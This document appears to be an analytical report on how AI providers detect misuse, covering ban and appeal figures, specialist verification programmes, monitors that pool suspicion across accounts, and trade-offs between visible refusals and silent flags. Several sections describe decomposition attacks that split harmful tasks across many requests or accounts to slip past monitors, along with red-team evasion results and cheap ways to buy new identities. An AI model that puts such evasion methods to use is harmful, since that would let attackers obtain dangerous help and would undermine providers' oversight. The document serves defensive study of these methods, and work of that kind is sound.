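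Better classifiers help ordinary users more than specialists. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained classifier that reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. If a provider could cut false flags by that much without missing more attackers, the chance that a user with two flags is an attacker would rise from 71 to 99 per cent in the first example. But the new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so specialists in those fields would still be flagged and the 9 per cent ceiling would remain.

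A provider needs another kind of evidence to prove more about a user than repeated flags can. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic didn't know whether the researchers intended to make a weapon. It acted because they had evaded its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Hiding a location is still imperfect evidence, since someone may do it only because the service isn't available in their country.

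### What ban and appeal figures show

Anthropic's figures for bans and successful appeals give some idea of how often bans are mistaken. *Platform Security* (Anthropic, 2025) gives the figures for the second half of 2024. No AI Lockout, a campaign about account closures, relays the appeal figures for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
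|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals. Bans rose almost eightfold between the second half of that year and the first half of 2026, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. This could mean that the company made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned people for different reasons. In August 2025 it said it banned accounts for breaching its Usage Policy. By January 2026 it also cited breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions, so the earlier and later totals may not be comparable.

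The overturned bans don't give an error rate either. The 42,000 that were overturned amount to 0.4 per cent of bans in the first half of 2026, but only about one banned account in 29 led to an appeal. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans in total would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The true number could still be far above 42,000, since some wrongly banned users will open another account or go to a competitor instead of appealing.

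The totals also don't show how many specialists lost access or how many attackers the company missed. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under that law.

### Verifying specialists

Providers increasingly try to identify specialists before their work triggers flags. The reason, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), is that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from someone who wants to repair it or someone who wants to break in. The company acknowledges that restrictions have hindered legitimate work, and bases access to riskier capabilities on identity and trust instead.

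Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware, and may have to provide a photo ID and a live selfie. The middle tier is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks on systems to test them. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The highest tier covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

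Verification takes time and excludes some legitimate users. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier in two days and the middle tier in two weeks, though high demand has slowed decisions on the middle tier. Approved users may still be blocked by mistake. The programme normally requires customers to let Anthropic store their data and have people review automated flags. Anthropic may turn down organisations because of the country they operate in, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

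Biologists face similar conditions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, but offers less restricted access only to selected institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires an organisation to have controls against misuse by its own staff, report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover certain legal costs if someone breaks the terms. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion without a refund. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program too. At an earlier stage, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, only the first participants had enrolled and the company's Fable models still blocked professional biology and drug development.

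These programmes can make flags more informative about users who don't join them. If 90 per cent of the specialists in the example verify themselves and no attackers do, the remaining specialists and attackers are equal in number. Repeated flags on an unverified account can then raise the chance that its user is an attacker to 50 per cent, or to 91 per cent if 99 per cent of specialists verify. A provider could reasonably act faster against unverified users, but this would hurt specialists who can't verify, such as a biologist who doesn't belong to an eligible institution.

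Some attackers may also pass the checks or take over an approved account. They would then face weaker filters, and the provider might dismiss their flags as a product of legitimate work. This is presumably why the security programme requires strong login protection and, for the two higher tiers, background checks, and why both companies keep monitoring the users they approve.

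## Experiments with monitors that compare accounts

Counting flags can miss an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, because the monitor may flag none of them. Researchers have therefore built monitors that look for a common purpose behind many requests, first within one account and later across all accounts. In their tests, these monitors catch more attackers than monitors that judge each request separately, but they also flag too many innocent people for a provider to ban users on this evidence alone.

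### How much an attacker gains by splitting a task

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measures how much a protected model helps someone who splits up a harmful task, and how easily a provider could detect the misuse. The attacker uses a weak open-weight model that will answer anything and a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task and combines the strong model's answers. The attacker's gain, called *uplift*, is the weak model's score with the strong model's help minus its score alone.

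Existing test questions couldn't measure this. Two versions of Claude answered more than 99.9 per cent of the questions in one leading set, so an attacker had no reason to split them. The researchers had a model write new multiple-choice questions and kept only those that protected models refused, weak models usually got wrong, and several strong, willing models answered in the same way. That left 50 questions on biology, about 1 per cent of the candidates, and 15 on cybersecurity. The researchers relied on agreement between the strong models instead of checking that the answers were right.

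When the attacker asked GPT-5 the biology questions directly, it refused so often that the attacker got only 1.3 per cent of them right. Splitting the questions raised the score to 45 per cent, or 51 per cent after the researchers trained the weak model to split them better. The best jailbreak reached 19 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, splitting raised the score from 3 to 46 per cent. The uplift is smaller than these increases suggest, because the weak model alone does about as well as random guessing, which would give 25 per cent with four options. Splitting also helps less when a model refuses less often. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the attacker scored 65 per cent by asking directly and 82 per cent by splitting the questions, while the best jailbreak reached 89 per cent.

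Many of the split requests failed too. GPT-5 answered 48 per cent of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42 per cent. If *p* is 0.48, the attacker gets about 1.1 failures for every answer, and each failure could leave a trace if the provider logs refusals. But these campaigns were short, with at most 12 requests to the strong model per question, and the attacker didn't need an answer to every request.

The uplift also depends on what the attacker can already do without the provider. Most of the tests used a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. When Brown and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, the attacker scored 73 per cent both with and without GPT-5's help, so even a perfect monitor on GPT-5 would not have lowered the score.

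### Remembering a user's most suspicious requests

The researchers compared monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard, a widely used classifier that judges each request alone, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

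They then built a stateful monitor that keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history. A language model processes these together and classifies the user as an attacker or not. Because the monitor keeps the most suspicious requests rather than the most recent, a run of harmless requests can't push the evidence out of memory. With a large model, Llama-3-70B, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller trained classifier it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the monitor's memory is of limited use without a capable enough model to process it.

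When the researchers set even the better monitor, the stateful one, to catch 90 per cent of attackers, between 81 and 87 per cent of its flags were wrong. (The paper labels these figures false positive rates, but in every row they equal one minus the share of flags that are right.) A monitor that judged requests one at a time did far worse when attackers hid their harmful requests among many others. If one in 1,000 of an attacker's requests was harmful, 99.7 per cent of its flags were wrong, compared with 86 per cent for the stateful monitor.

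The test was hard because the harmless requests came from splitting up questions on sensitive biology that models are willing to answer. The innocent users therefore resembled the specialists who pose a problem for any rule based on repeated flags. The test was easy in another respect, because the monitor assumes that each person keeps one account. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could switch accounts, but argue that switching takes effort and money and may itself look unusual to the provider.

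### Pooling suspicion across accounts

A year later, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. Prompted partly by a real espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed, they first built an attack that spreads one cybersecurity task across many accounts. A supervising model gives small jobs to separate *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) without revealing the overall goal to any of them.

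The targets were exercises from hacking competitions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 37 per cent of them when it directed disguised GPT-5.2 agents. GLM-5, a stronger supervisor, solved 90 per cent both alone and with disguised agents. As in the 2025 benchmark, the hosted model mainly helps an attacker whose own model is much weaker.

A standard monitor, which reads one agent's conversation at a time, caught about 20 per cent of these distributed attacks but nearly all attacks that split a task within a single conversation, at similar false alarm rates. Distributed attacks could also complete at least twice as many actions before the monitor reacted.

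The new monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, which can come from any account. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
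4. If the cluster has gathered enough suspicion, a second monitor reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones and decides whether to block it.

The fourth step adds up the highest suspicion scores in the cluster, so several weak signals can trigger a review that none would trigger alone. Suppose the system adds the five highest scores and the threshold is 1.5. Five requests that each score 0.4 add up to 2.0 and trigger a review, even if each came from a different account. The second monitor also reviews any request that is almost suspicious enough to refuse.

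A provider that groups a million past conversations into 1,000 clusters needs only 1,000 comparisons for each new request, instead of a million. Few requests reach the second monitor, so about 99 per cent of traffic has negligible extra delay.

### Results in simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attack tasks among harmless conversations from coding and web agents, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with new harmless samples. An attack task counts as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation counts as a false positive if the monitor blocks anything in it.

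| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor does better in every comparison. In the heavier traffic, it catches 85 per cent of campaigns with less than half as many false positives. The researchers report that its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show by how much, because the false positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic.

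The standard monitor also does much better here than in the earlier comparison, where it caught 20 per cent of distributed attacks. The main test used more tasks and counted a single blocked request as success, so that figure shouldn't be read as a general detection rate.

The stateful monitor also catches attacks about 30 per cent earlier. At the 85 per cent setting, the researchers' measure of harmful steps before detection was 25.4, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3 per cent of campaigns. Some of this improvement comes from catching more campaigns, because the measure counts a missed campaign at its full length.

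These false positive rates would be high for a real service. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. At 4.30 per cent, the monitor would block something in about 1,170 of the harmless conversations, more than four for every harmful conversation. Harmful use is probably much rarer than one conversation in 100 on a large service, which would make the ratio worse. The rates are also a poor guide to how often the monitor would wrongly flag security testers, because the harmless traffic came mostly from ordinary coding and web tasks. A provider could reasonably use this monitor to refuse a request or call in a human reviewer, but not to ban everyone it flags.

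### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attacks over 2,985 sessions, using 1,159 user IDs. They knew much more about how the monitor worked than real attackers would, because they could see details such as the suspicion scores and the cluster each request joined. They could also clear the monitor's memory.

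The red team found two weaknesses. An attacker could disguise related requests so they landed in different clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false positives. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters, removing duplicates and showing the second monitor only the most suspicious examples.

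The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variants of the same idea, and they kept doing so after switching user IDs. The variants were close to each other, so the second monitor could compare them. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More history from the same conversation helped at first but soon stopped making a difference.

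The earlier calculation for actors who replace their accounts after each ban assumed that each new account faced the same risk as the last. But if the provider recognizes variants of earlier failures, a new account starts at a higher risk. The exercise didn't measure the risk per attempt, so it's unclear how much higher.

The improved monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the red team split a task within one conversation, but 116 of 644 attempts to mislead the second monitor succeeded. The researchers say that an attacker who disguises tasks carefully or has a strong jailbreak can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

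### TwinGate and the cost of failed attempts

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) goes further, with a monitor that uses no account data, only the text of requests. The paper assumes that the provider sees one anonymous stream of requests and can't trust session IDs or network addresses.

Two parts of the same harmful task may be about different subjects, so grouping texts by ordinary similarity can miss the connection. The researchers therefore trained an embedding model to place parts of the same harmful task close together and harmless requests far from them. They didn't train it to group harmless requests together, since innocent people asking about similar things could then look like a coordinated attack.

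When a new request arrives, TwinGate first checks whether it nearly duplicates an earlier one. If so, it repeats the earlier decision, which keeps common harmless questions from being blocked. Otherwise it compares the request's embedding *z* with those of earlier requests and blocks the request if

max (*z* · *z*ⱼ) > *τ*,

where *z*ⱼ is the embedding of earlier request *j* and *τ* is a similarity threshold. One close match is enough.

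Sun and colleagues assembled 3.62 million requests to train and test the monitor. These include parts of 8,681 harmful tasks and 250,625 harmless tasks, as well as 603,842 separate harmless requests. The same models split both kinds of task, so the monitor couldn't tell them apart by writing style. The researchers reserved a tenth of the data for testing and kept all parts of each task together, so the test tasks were new to the monitor.

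TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76 per cent of the harmful tasks, while blocking fewer than 0.2 per cent of harmless requests. The first block came on average at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one would delay the first block to request 3.40 and catch fewer tasks. At the same detection rate, a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests had nearly 100 times as many false positives.

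In a separate test, the most relevant one for long campaigns, an automated attacker could keep trying after a block. Without a defence, it succeeded about 99 per cent of the time. TwinGate reduced this to about 9 per cent, partly because it stores failed attempts, which makes later requests for the same goal easier to recognize. Rewording the requests raised the success rate to 16 per cent, and giving the attacker full access to the embedding model raised it to 18 per cent. In each case, allowing more attempts made little difference.

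In the retry calculation, by contrast, an actor with unlimited tries always finishes because *p* stays the same. If *p* instead starts at 0.2 and halves after each failure, the actor has only about a 35 per cent chance of ever passing a single step, even with unlimited tries and no risk of a ban. Sun and colleagues make a similar argument about the phrasings an attacker can use. If every earlier request rules out a fraction *γ* of the phrasings that would work, (1 − *γ*)ⁱ⁻¹ of them remain for request *i*. With *γ* = 0.3, only 4 per cent are left by the tenth request, so an attacker choosing at random would need about 25 tries to find one. This assumes that each request rules out phrasings independently, which may not hold for a skilled attacker.

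TwinGate's effect depends on how long it keeps records of past requests. It handles more than 1,700 requests per second, but a single graphics processor can store only about 6 million records, so at full speed the memory would fill in about an hour. Merging similar records helps, and detection held up when the memory could hold records equal to 25 per cent of the requests. Detection began to decline at 15 per cent and dropped sharply at 10 per cent. A provider can add hardware, but a patient attacker might still wait until the records of earlier requests are gone.

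TwinGate always lets the first request through because it has nothing to compare it with. It may also block an innocent person because a stranger asked something related. At a false positive rate of 0.2 per cent, 10 million harmless requests would produce 20,000 mistaken blocks. The results also may not carry over to other kinds of task, because Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) later found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that none of ten monitoring policies stopped attacks within their limits on false blocks.

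### Detection without a penalty

TwinGate doesn't identify who sent a request, so it can't be used to ban anyone. It lowers *p* but leaves the stopping risk *h* at zero. The monitor that pools suspicion across accounts could also lead to bans, because its clusters contain requests from known accounts. But a cluster doesn't prove that those accounts belong to one person. Many people attempt the same hacking exercises, for instance, and their requests might look much like one distributed campaign. A provider would have to investigate, because unlike the researchers, it wouldn't already know which conversations were attacks.

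The tests probably also make detection look easier than it is. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that benchmark results are likely to overstate real safety, because attackers can invent methods that a benchmark doesn't contain. They tested 17 monitor set-ups that each read a single conversation. Some were good at distinguishing harmful conversations from harmless ones, but all were poor at identifying when a split task became harmful.

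None of these experiments imposed a penalty on the attacker. Like the participants in Anthropic's bounty programme, the red team had little reason to limit its attempts, and the similarity between those attempts helped the monitor. An attacker who feared a ban would give the monitor less to compare, or might not try at all.

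## Limits when accounts cannot be tied to one person

A monitor that compares accounts can find requests that look related, but it can't identify who receives the answers. This matters most when innocent people make the same requests as an attacker. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, published in August 2026, Sun and colleagues prove that in this situation even a monitor that interprets every request perfectly must either let attacks through or block innocent users. Their proof assumes that an attacker loses nothing when an attempt is blocked. Providers can change that, but attackers can cheaply get around the mildest measures, and the stricter ones require users to give up some privacy.

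### One attacker or three strangers

Sun and colleagues define a *linkable group* as a set of requests that the provider can connect, for example because they come from one account. They define an *access coalition* as whoever can put a set of answers together. The two often differ. One attacker may use ten accounts that look unrelated, while fifty colleagues who never share their answers may use one company account.

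Suppose a harmful program needs three ordinary pieces of code, and three new accounts each ask for one of them. An attacker may own all three accounts and assemble the answers on a private computer, or the accounts may belong to three unrelated programmers who need the code for their own work. The provider's records can be identical in both cases, down to the wording and timing of the requests. If they are, a monitor that works from those records will treat the attacker and the programmers the same way.

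Analysing the requests more closely doesn't help, because embeddings, suspicion scores and draft answers all derive from the requests and so are also the same in both cases. The provider needs separate evidence, such as proof that one person controls the accounts.

### The price of blocking without knowing

The provider can still stop the attack by withholding one piece. Suppose 30 innocent people ask for X, 20 for Y and 10 for Z. Blocking every request for Z stops the attacker and inconveniences ten innocent people. If the provider tosses a coin beforehand and blocks Z only on heads, it blocks five innocent requests on average and the attacker succeeds half the time. In general,

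attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the number of innocent requests for the same pieces an attacker needs that the provider expects to block during a campaign. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. It equals the number of innocent requests for the piece of each harmful task with the fewest such requests, added up across all tasks. No monitor can stop every attack while blocking fewer innocent requests if the attacker gets one try per piece, the tasks don't share pieces, and nothing in the records distinguishes the attacker's request from the innocent ones.

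Sun and colleagues assembled 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 comparable innocent requests, for which *D* is 1,998. Stopping every attack would therefore require blocking 17.5 per cent of the innocent requests. A provider willing to block only 1 per cent of them would let 94 per cent of attacks through.

The formula also implies that a provider is better off when a harmful project needs something few other people want. An unusual laboratory technique might be easier to restrict than a common software function, but the researchers tested only software.

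### Regular customers and repeated attempts

The provider can do much better if innocent users keep returning through accounts it recognizes. It can then choose one necessary piece of each task and block the first request for that piece from any group it hasn't seen before. In the most favourable case, all innocent requests for a piece come from one stable group, so the provider wrongly blocks one request per task, for a total of 91, or about 0.8 per cent of the comparable innocent requests. This rule stops every attacker who uses new accounts and tries only once.

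Retries take away this advantage. A blocked attacker can try again, but so can a blocked innocent user, and the provider has to keep blocking both because it can't tell them apart. If everyone makes up to *R* attempts per piece,

attack success = max(0, 1 − *β* / (*d*[*R* − (*R* − 1)*β*])),

where *β* is the share of comparable innocent requests that the provider blocks, and *d* is the share it would need to block to stop every attack if nobody retried. In the favourable case, *d* is 0.8 per cent. With *β* at 1 per cent, attack success is zero after one attempt, 37 per cent after two and 92 per cent after sixteen.

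The table shows attack success at the same 1 per cent limit when innocent users are harder to recognize. The middle row gives the median of 800 arrangements the researchers sampled, and the last row follows from the formula.

| How innocent users appear | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| In stable, recognizable groups | 0% | 92% |
| In a mixture of groups | 80% | 99% |
| Always through new accounts | 94% | 99.6% |

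The effect of retries depends on how the provider counts its mistakes. In the count above, an innocent user who is blocked sixteen times adds sixteen mistakes. Sun and colleagues also give a formula that counts only the innocent users who never get an answer, and the number of attempts does not affect its result. Retries are therefore less of a problem than the table suggests for a provider that cares mainly about how many people it turns away.

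The calculation also assumes that innocent users retry as persistently as attackers. If innocent users give up sooner, persistence could help identify attackers, though an attacker can hide it by using a new account for every try. An attacker who can see the decisions can also learn which kinds of request tend to pass.

### Ten policies tested

To test practical monitors, the researchers needed tasks that an attacker could complete only by splitting them. They kept a task if commercial models refused it outright, the attacker's own open-weight model couldn't complete it alone, a hosted model supplied every piece when asked for each one separately, and the assembled pieces worked. An AI model then wrote innocent requests for each piece, and the researchers kept those whose answers passed the same software tests. During the experiment, they rotated which request belonged to the attacker without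 changing anything the monitor could see.

The researchers compared ten policies, from no defence to a privileged monitor that knew exactly which piece each request would supply. A policy was admissible if it blocked at most 1 per cent of comparable innocent requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. The main test used 21 of the 91 tasks and allowed one attempt per piece.

The best admissible practical monitor let 97.6 per cent of attacks through. It kept a running summary of related requests for a language model to judge. It blocked 0.65 per cent of the attackers' requests and 0.64 per cent of the comparable innocent ones, so it was barely better than blocking at random. Three other monitors let about 94 per cent of attacks through, but blocked too many innocent requests to be admissible.

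The privileged monitor stopped every attack when it combined requests from all users, but it also blocked 22 per cent of comparable innocent requests. When it kept a separate record for each account, attackers with new accounts always succeeded. On tasks unlike those used to set up the defences, every admissible policy let at least 99 per cent of attacks through after one attempt and all of them after two.

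The practical monitors had some avoidable handicaps. Four relied on a small language model that read only the first 400 characters of each request, and for nearly all the innocent requests those characters contained only background text. The version of TwinGate in the test read less than 5 per cent of a typical request. These problems probably don't explain the whole result, because the monitors still couldn't reliably tell attack requests from innocent ones after the researchers removed the background text. The privileged monitor is stronger evidence, since it never misread a request and still had to block so many innocent ones.

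A provider might accept blocking some innocent requests if few of its customers ask for the pieces in question. In one test, comparable requests made up only 0.061 per cent of innocent traffic, so blocking a quarter of them would affect about one in 6,500 innocent requests. Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic lowers this rate without reducing the number of people affected. Those people would often be specialists, who already trigger more than their share of flags.

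### Why earlier monitors did better

TwinGate and the monitor that Brown and colleagues built to pool suspicion across accounts both caught most attacks in their own tests. The harmless traffic in Brown's test had little to do with hacking, so a cluster of suspicious, closely related requests was likely to belong to an attack. Sun and colleagues tested TwinGate without pairing each attack request with innocent requests for the same piece. The later test includes at least ten innocent requests for every piece, so a cluster may consist mostly of requests from people unrelated to the attack.

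Monitors stopped far fewer attacks when there were more comparable innocent requests. In a version of the later test with one innocent request for each attack request, the running-summary monitor let 40 per cent of attacks through after one attempt and 84 per cent after five. With about twelve innocent requests for each attack request, no admissible monitor stopped as much as 1 per cent of attacks.

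The results are compatible. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps when the parts of an attack leave enough related evidence, while the proof shows what a careful attacker could achieve with accounts the provider cannot connect. Many real attackers are less careful, and providers have connected these attackers' accounts and closed the networks.

### Making new identities expensive

In the model, a blocked request never leads to a ban or a police report, so the stopping risk *h* is zero. Sun and colleagues name two remedies: linking accounts reliably and imposing costs on new identities or retries. But a provider can't simply ban everyone it blocks, because it blocks innocent users about as often as attackers. The penalty has to affect attackers more, and a cost for new identities does this because an innocent user usually needs only one account.

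New identities would have to be expensive to stop short campaigns, because attackers need few of them. In one set of tests, attackers used a new identity for every request and had up to five attempts per piece. They needed only 3.5 identities on average when nothing stopped them and 5.4 against the monitor that blocked them most.

**Phone numbers** are cheap. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to get a fake account past a text-message check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers face photo ID rules. At those prices, 5.4 identities would cost about $1.40 in the US and $27 in Japan. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked only 21 per cent of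 the time, while another's worked more than 90 per cent.

The index covers social media and commercial platforms, so prices for AI accounts may differ. OpenAI lets customers use one phone number to verify up to three accounts when they first create API keys, which makes each account cheaper. The search for a universal jailbreak took roughly 3,400 attempts. Using a new number for every attempt would cost about $900 at the US price and about $17,000 at the Japanese price, both within the $30,000 budget of Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical novice.

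Identity documents create a much stronger link. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify their identity for only one account or organization, and may lose access if they try again. The rule was looser in 2025, when each ID could verify one organization every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). But the check applies only to certain products and features, and people who fail it keep their existing access. An attacker can therefore avoid it if an unverified account gives them what they need.

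Attackers can also buy accounts that have already passed an identity check. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a seller offering TikTok accounts that appear to have completed China's real-name registration. A provider that bans such an account may identify only the person whose documents the seller used.

These checks also require users to hand over sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the outside company Persona holds the ID photos and selfies that some users must submit, but Anthropic can view them when necessary and may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal demand. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic's July 2026 privacy policy also lists facial geometry templates, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. TechRadar found that the plan had already worried some users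 in April.

Payment data can link accounts even when users haven't provided identity documents. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), the earlier study of how much attackers gain by splitting tasks, suggests stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to use, but doesn't measure how well they would work. Matching payment cards might link an attacker's accounts, but it could also link innocent colleagues who share a card, and it would miss someone who uses several cards or a free service.

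**Reputation** means giving established accounts more freedom than new ones, as in the favourable case above. It requires no documents, but it penalizes newcomers and works poorly when many innocent users arrive through new accounts. A patient attacker could also establish several accounts in advance.

Rate limits would hardly affect the short campaigns in the test, but they could slow a long search much more. At 100 requests a day, 3,400 attempts would take 34 days instead of the 30 hours they took in Anthropic's bounty programme. An attacker with ten accounts would need only three and a half days, so the limit has to apply to the person rather than the account.

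### Limiting people without naming them

A provider could apply limits to each person without learning their name. *Personhood credentials* (2024) proposes that a trusted issuer check each person once, perhaps with a passport, and give them a single digital credential. When someone opens an account, the provider learns only that they hold a valid credential and, if they agree, that they haven't used it on that service before. The provider could then allow one account per person and make bans hard to evade.

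But the limit is one credential per person *per issuer*. If a provider accepted five issuers, one person could get five accounts, about as many as the attackers used in the test. People can also lend, sell or lose their credentials. The issuer also needs a way to tell people apart. *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of the idea, describes one system that scans irises and others in which members vouch for each other. The 2024 proposal also warns that a government might force providers to hand over records. A credential is fully private only if it protects its holder's privacy even then.

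The credential issuer also has to be honest. In *Trollthrottle* (2020), a design for making fake grassroots campaigns more expensive, a corrupt issuer and a corrupt verifier could together create unlimited credentials. The design adds a public record of how many users each verifier has approved, so that outsiders can notice suspicious numbers. Some of the technical groundwork is unfinished. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a web standard for digital credentials that was still a working draft in October 2026.

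Another proposal replaces the identity check with a deposit. In *ZK API Usage Credits*, the Ethereum developers Buterin and Crapis describe a way to pay for AI requests without letting the provider link them to each other. A user who tries to spend the same credit twice reveals a secret key and can lose the deposit. According to index.vn, the proposal adds a second deposit to enforce the provider's rules against jailbreaks and requests for weapon instructions.

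Taking money from a user's deposit when a request is flagged would make failed attempts costly even when accounts cannot be linked to one person. But mistaken flags would cost innocent users money, especially those who send many requests. The deposit would also have to be large enough to deter an attacker and small enough for ordinary customers to afford.

The system may also be less anonymous than it looks. A former Hugging Face engineer, commenting on *ZK API Usage Credits*, argued that a provider could use response times and answer lengths to group requests by user. Another commenter noted that the deposit is a public transaction, which can be traced to the user through identity checks at a cryptocurrency exchange. Both weaknesses harm privacy, but they would also let an investigator recover some of the links that the system is meant to remove. If the anonymity held, the provider could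 take an attacker's deposit but couldn't tell the police who the attacker was.

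## Visible refusals compared with silent flags

A refusal stops one request, but the attacker also learns that the request failed, which can help them write a better one. A provider can flag the request silently instead, but then an honest user can't correct a mistaken flag, and an attacker may keep receiving useful answers. For dangerous requests, a visible block is usually the better choice. Secrecy is most useful alongside the block, to hide how the provider counts flags and when it imposes a ban.

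### Four possible responses

When a monitor marks a request as suspicious, the provider can refuse and explain why, block the request without giving a reason, quietly give a weaker answer, or answer normally and flag the account.

| Response | What the user learns | What the provider learns | Help that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | That the request failed, and roughly why | Whether the user stops, appeals or tries again | None from this request |
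| Unexplained block | That the request failed | The same, though a retry is weaker evidence of bad intent | None from this request |
| Quiet switch or weaker answer | Nothing, unless the drop in quality is noticeable | What the user does when they suspect nothing | Whatever the weaker answer contains |
| Normal answer, silent flag | Nothing until the provider acts | The most about the user's plans | The whole answer |

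Explaining a refusal makes the user's later behaviour easier to interpret. Someone who gets an unexplained error may send the same request five times because they think the service is faulty. Rewording a request five times after a clear refusal is more suspicious, although a specialist who thinks the refusal was a mistake might do the same.

Visible responses also make mistakes easier to notice. A virologist who sees a refusal can rephrase the question, appeal or apply for verified access, and any complaint helps the provider find errors in its classifier. If the system instead gives a worse answer without saying so, the virologist may rely on it, and the provider may never hear about the error. Secrecy is unfair to people who have done nothing wrong, because they can't contest a decision they don't know about.

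The argument for silent flags is that visible refusals help attackers learn which requests pass, so they can imitate them. Silence also lets evidence build up. A user who suspects nothing has no reason to change accounts, and their next few requests may show whether they asked about poisons to write a novel or to plan a murder. Banks keep their reports about suspicious customers secret for a similar reason.

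### Curious, impulsive and determined users

A clear refusal is probably enough to stop a curious user who only wants to see what the model will say. If the system silently flags the request instead, this user gets the answer, and harmless flags accumulate in the records that investigators have to read.

An impulsive user, such as someone in a rage, may act on a single answer within the hour. Refusing gives that person time to reconsider. Answering normally and silently flagging the request is the most dangerous choice here, because the flag helps only if someone reviews it before the user acts. A provider that wants to alert the police can still refuse openly and make the referral without telling the user.

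A determined attacker expects refusals and uses them to improve the next attempt. Silent measures hinder this attacker most, but the attacker may detect them by asking questions with known answers or by sending the same request from two accounts. A novice would find these checks harder and could waste weeks on a quietly weakened answer. Computer security teams similarly use decoy systems to keep intruders busy while watching what they do.

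When the first suspicious request arrives, the provider rarely knows what kind of user sent it. Its response therefore needs to be safe for an impulsive user and fair to a curious one, even if it gives a determined attacker some feedback.

### How much feedback matters

Suppose a monitor flags half of an attacker's requests, and the third flag ends the campaign. If the provider blocks flagged requests, the attacker must get enough answers from unflagged requests to finish before the third flag. If the provider flags requests silently, the attacker gets every answer until the third flag. The table gives the attacker's chance of finishing.

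| Provider's response | Five answers needed | Ten answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visible blocks, attacker learns nothing | 23% | 2% |
| Visible blocks, attacker learns from each one | 78% | 47% |
| Silent flags | 69% | 9% |

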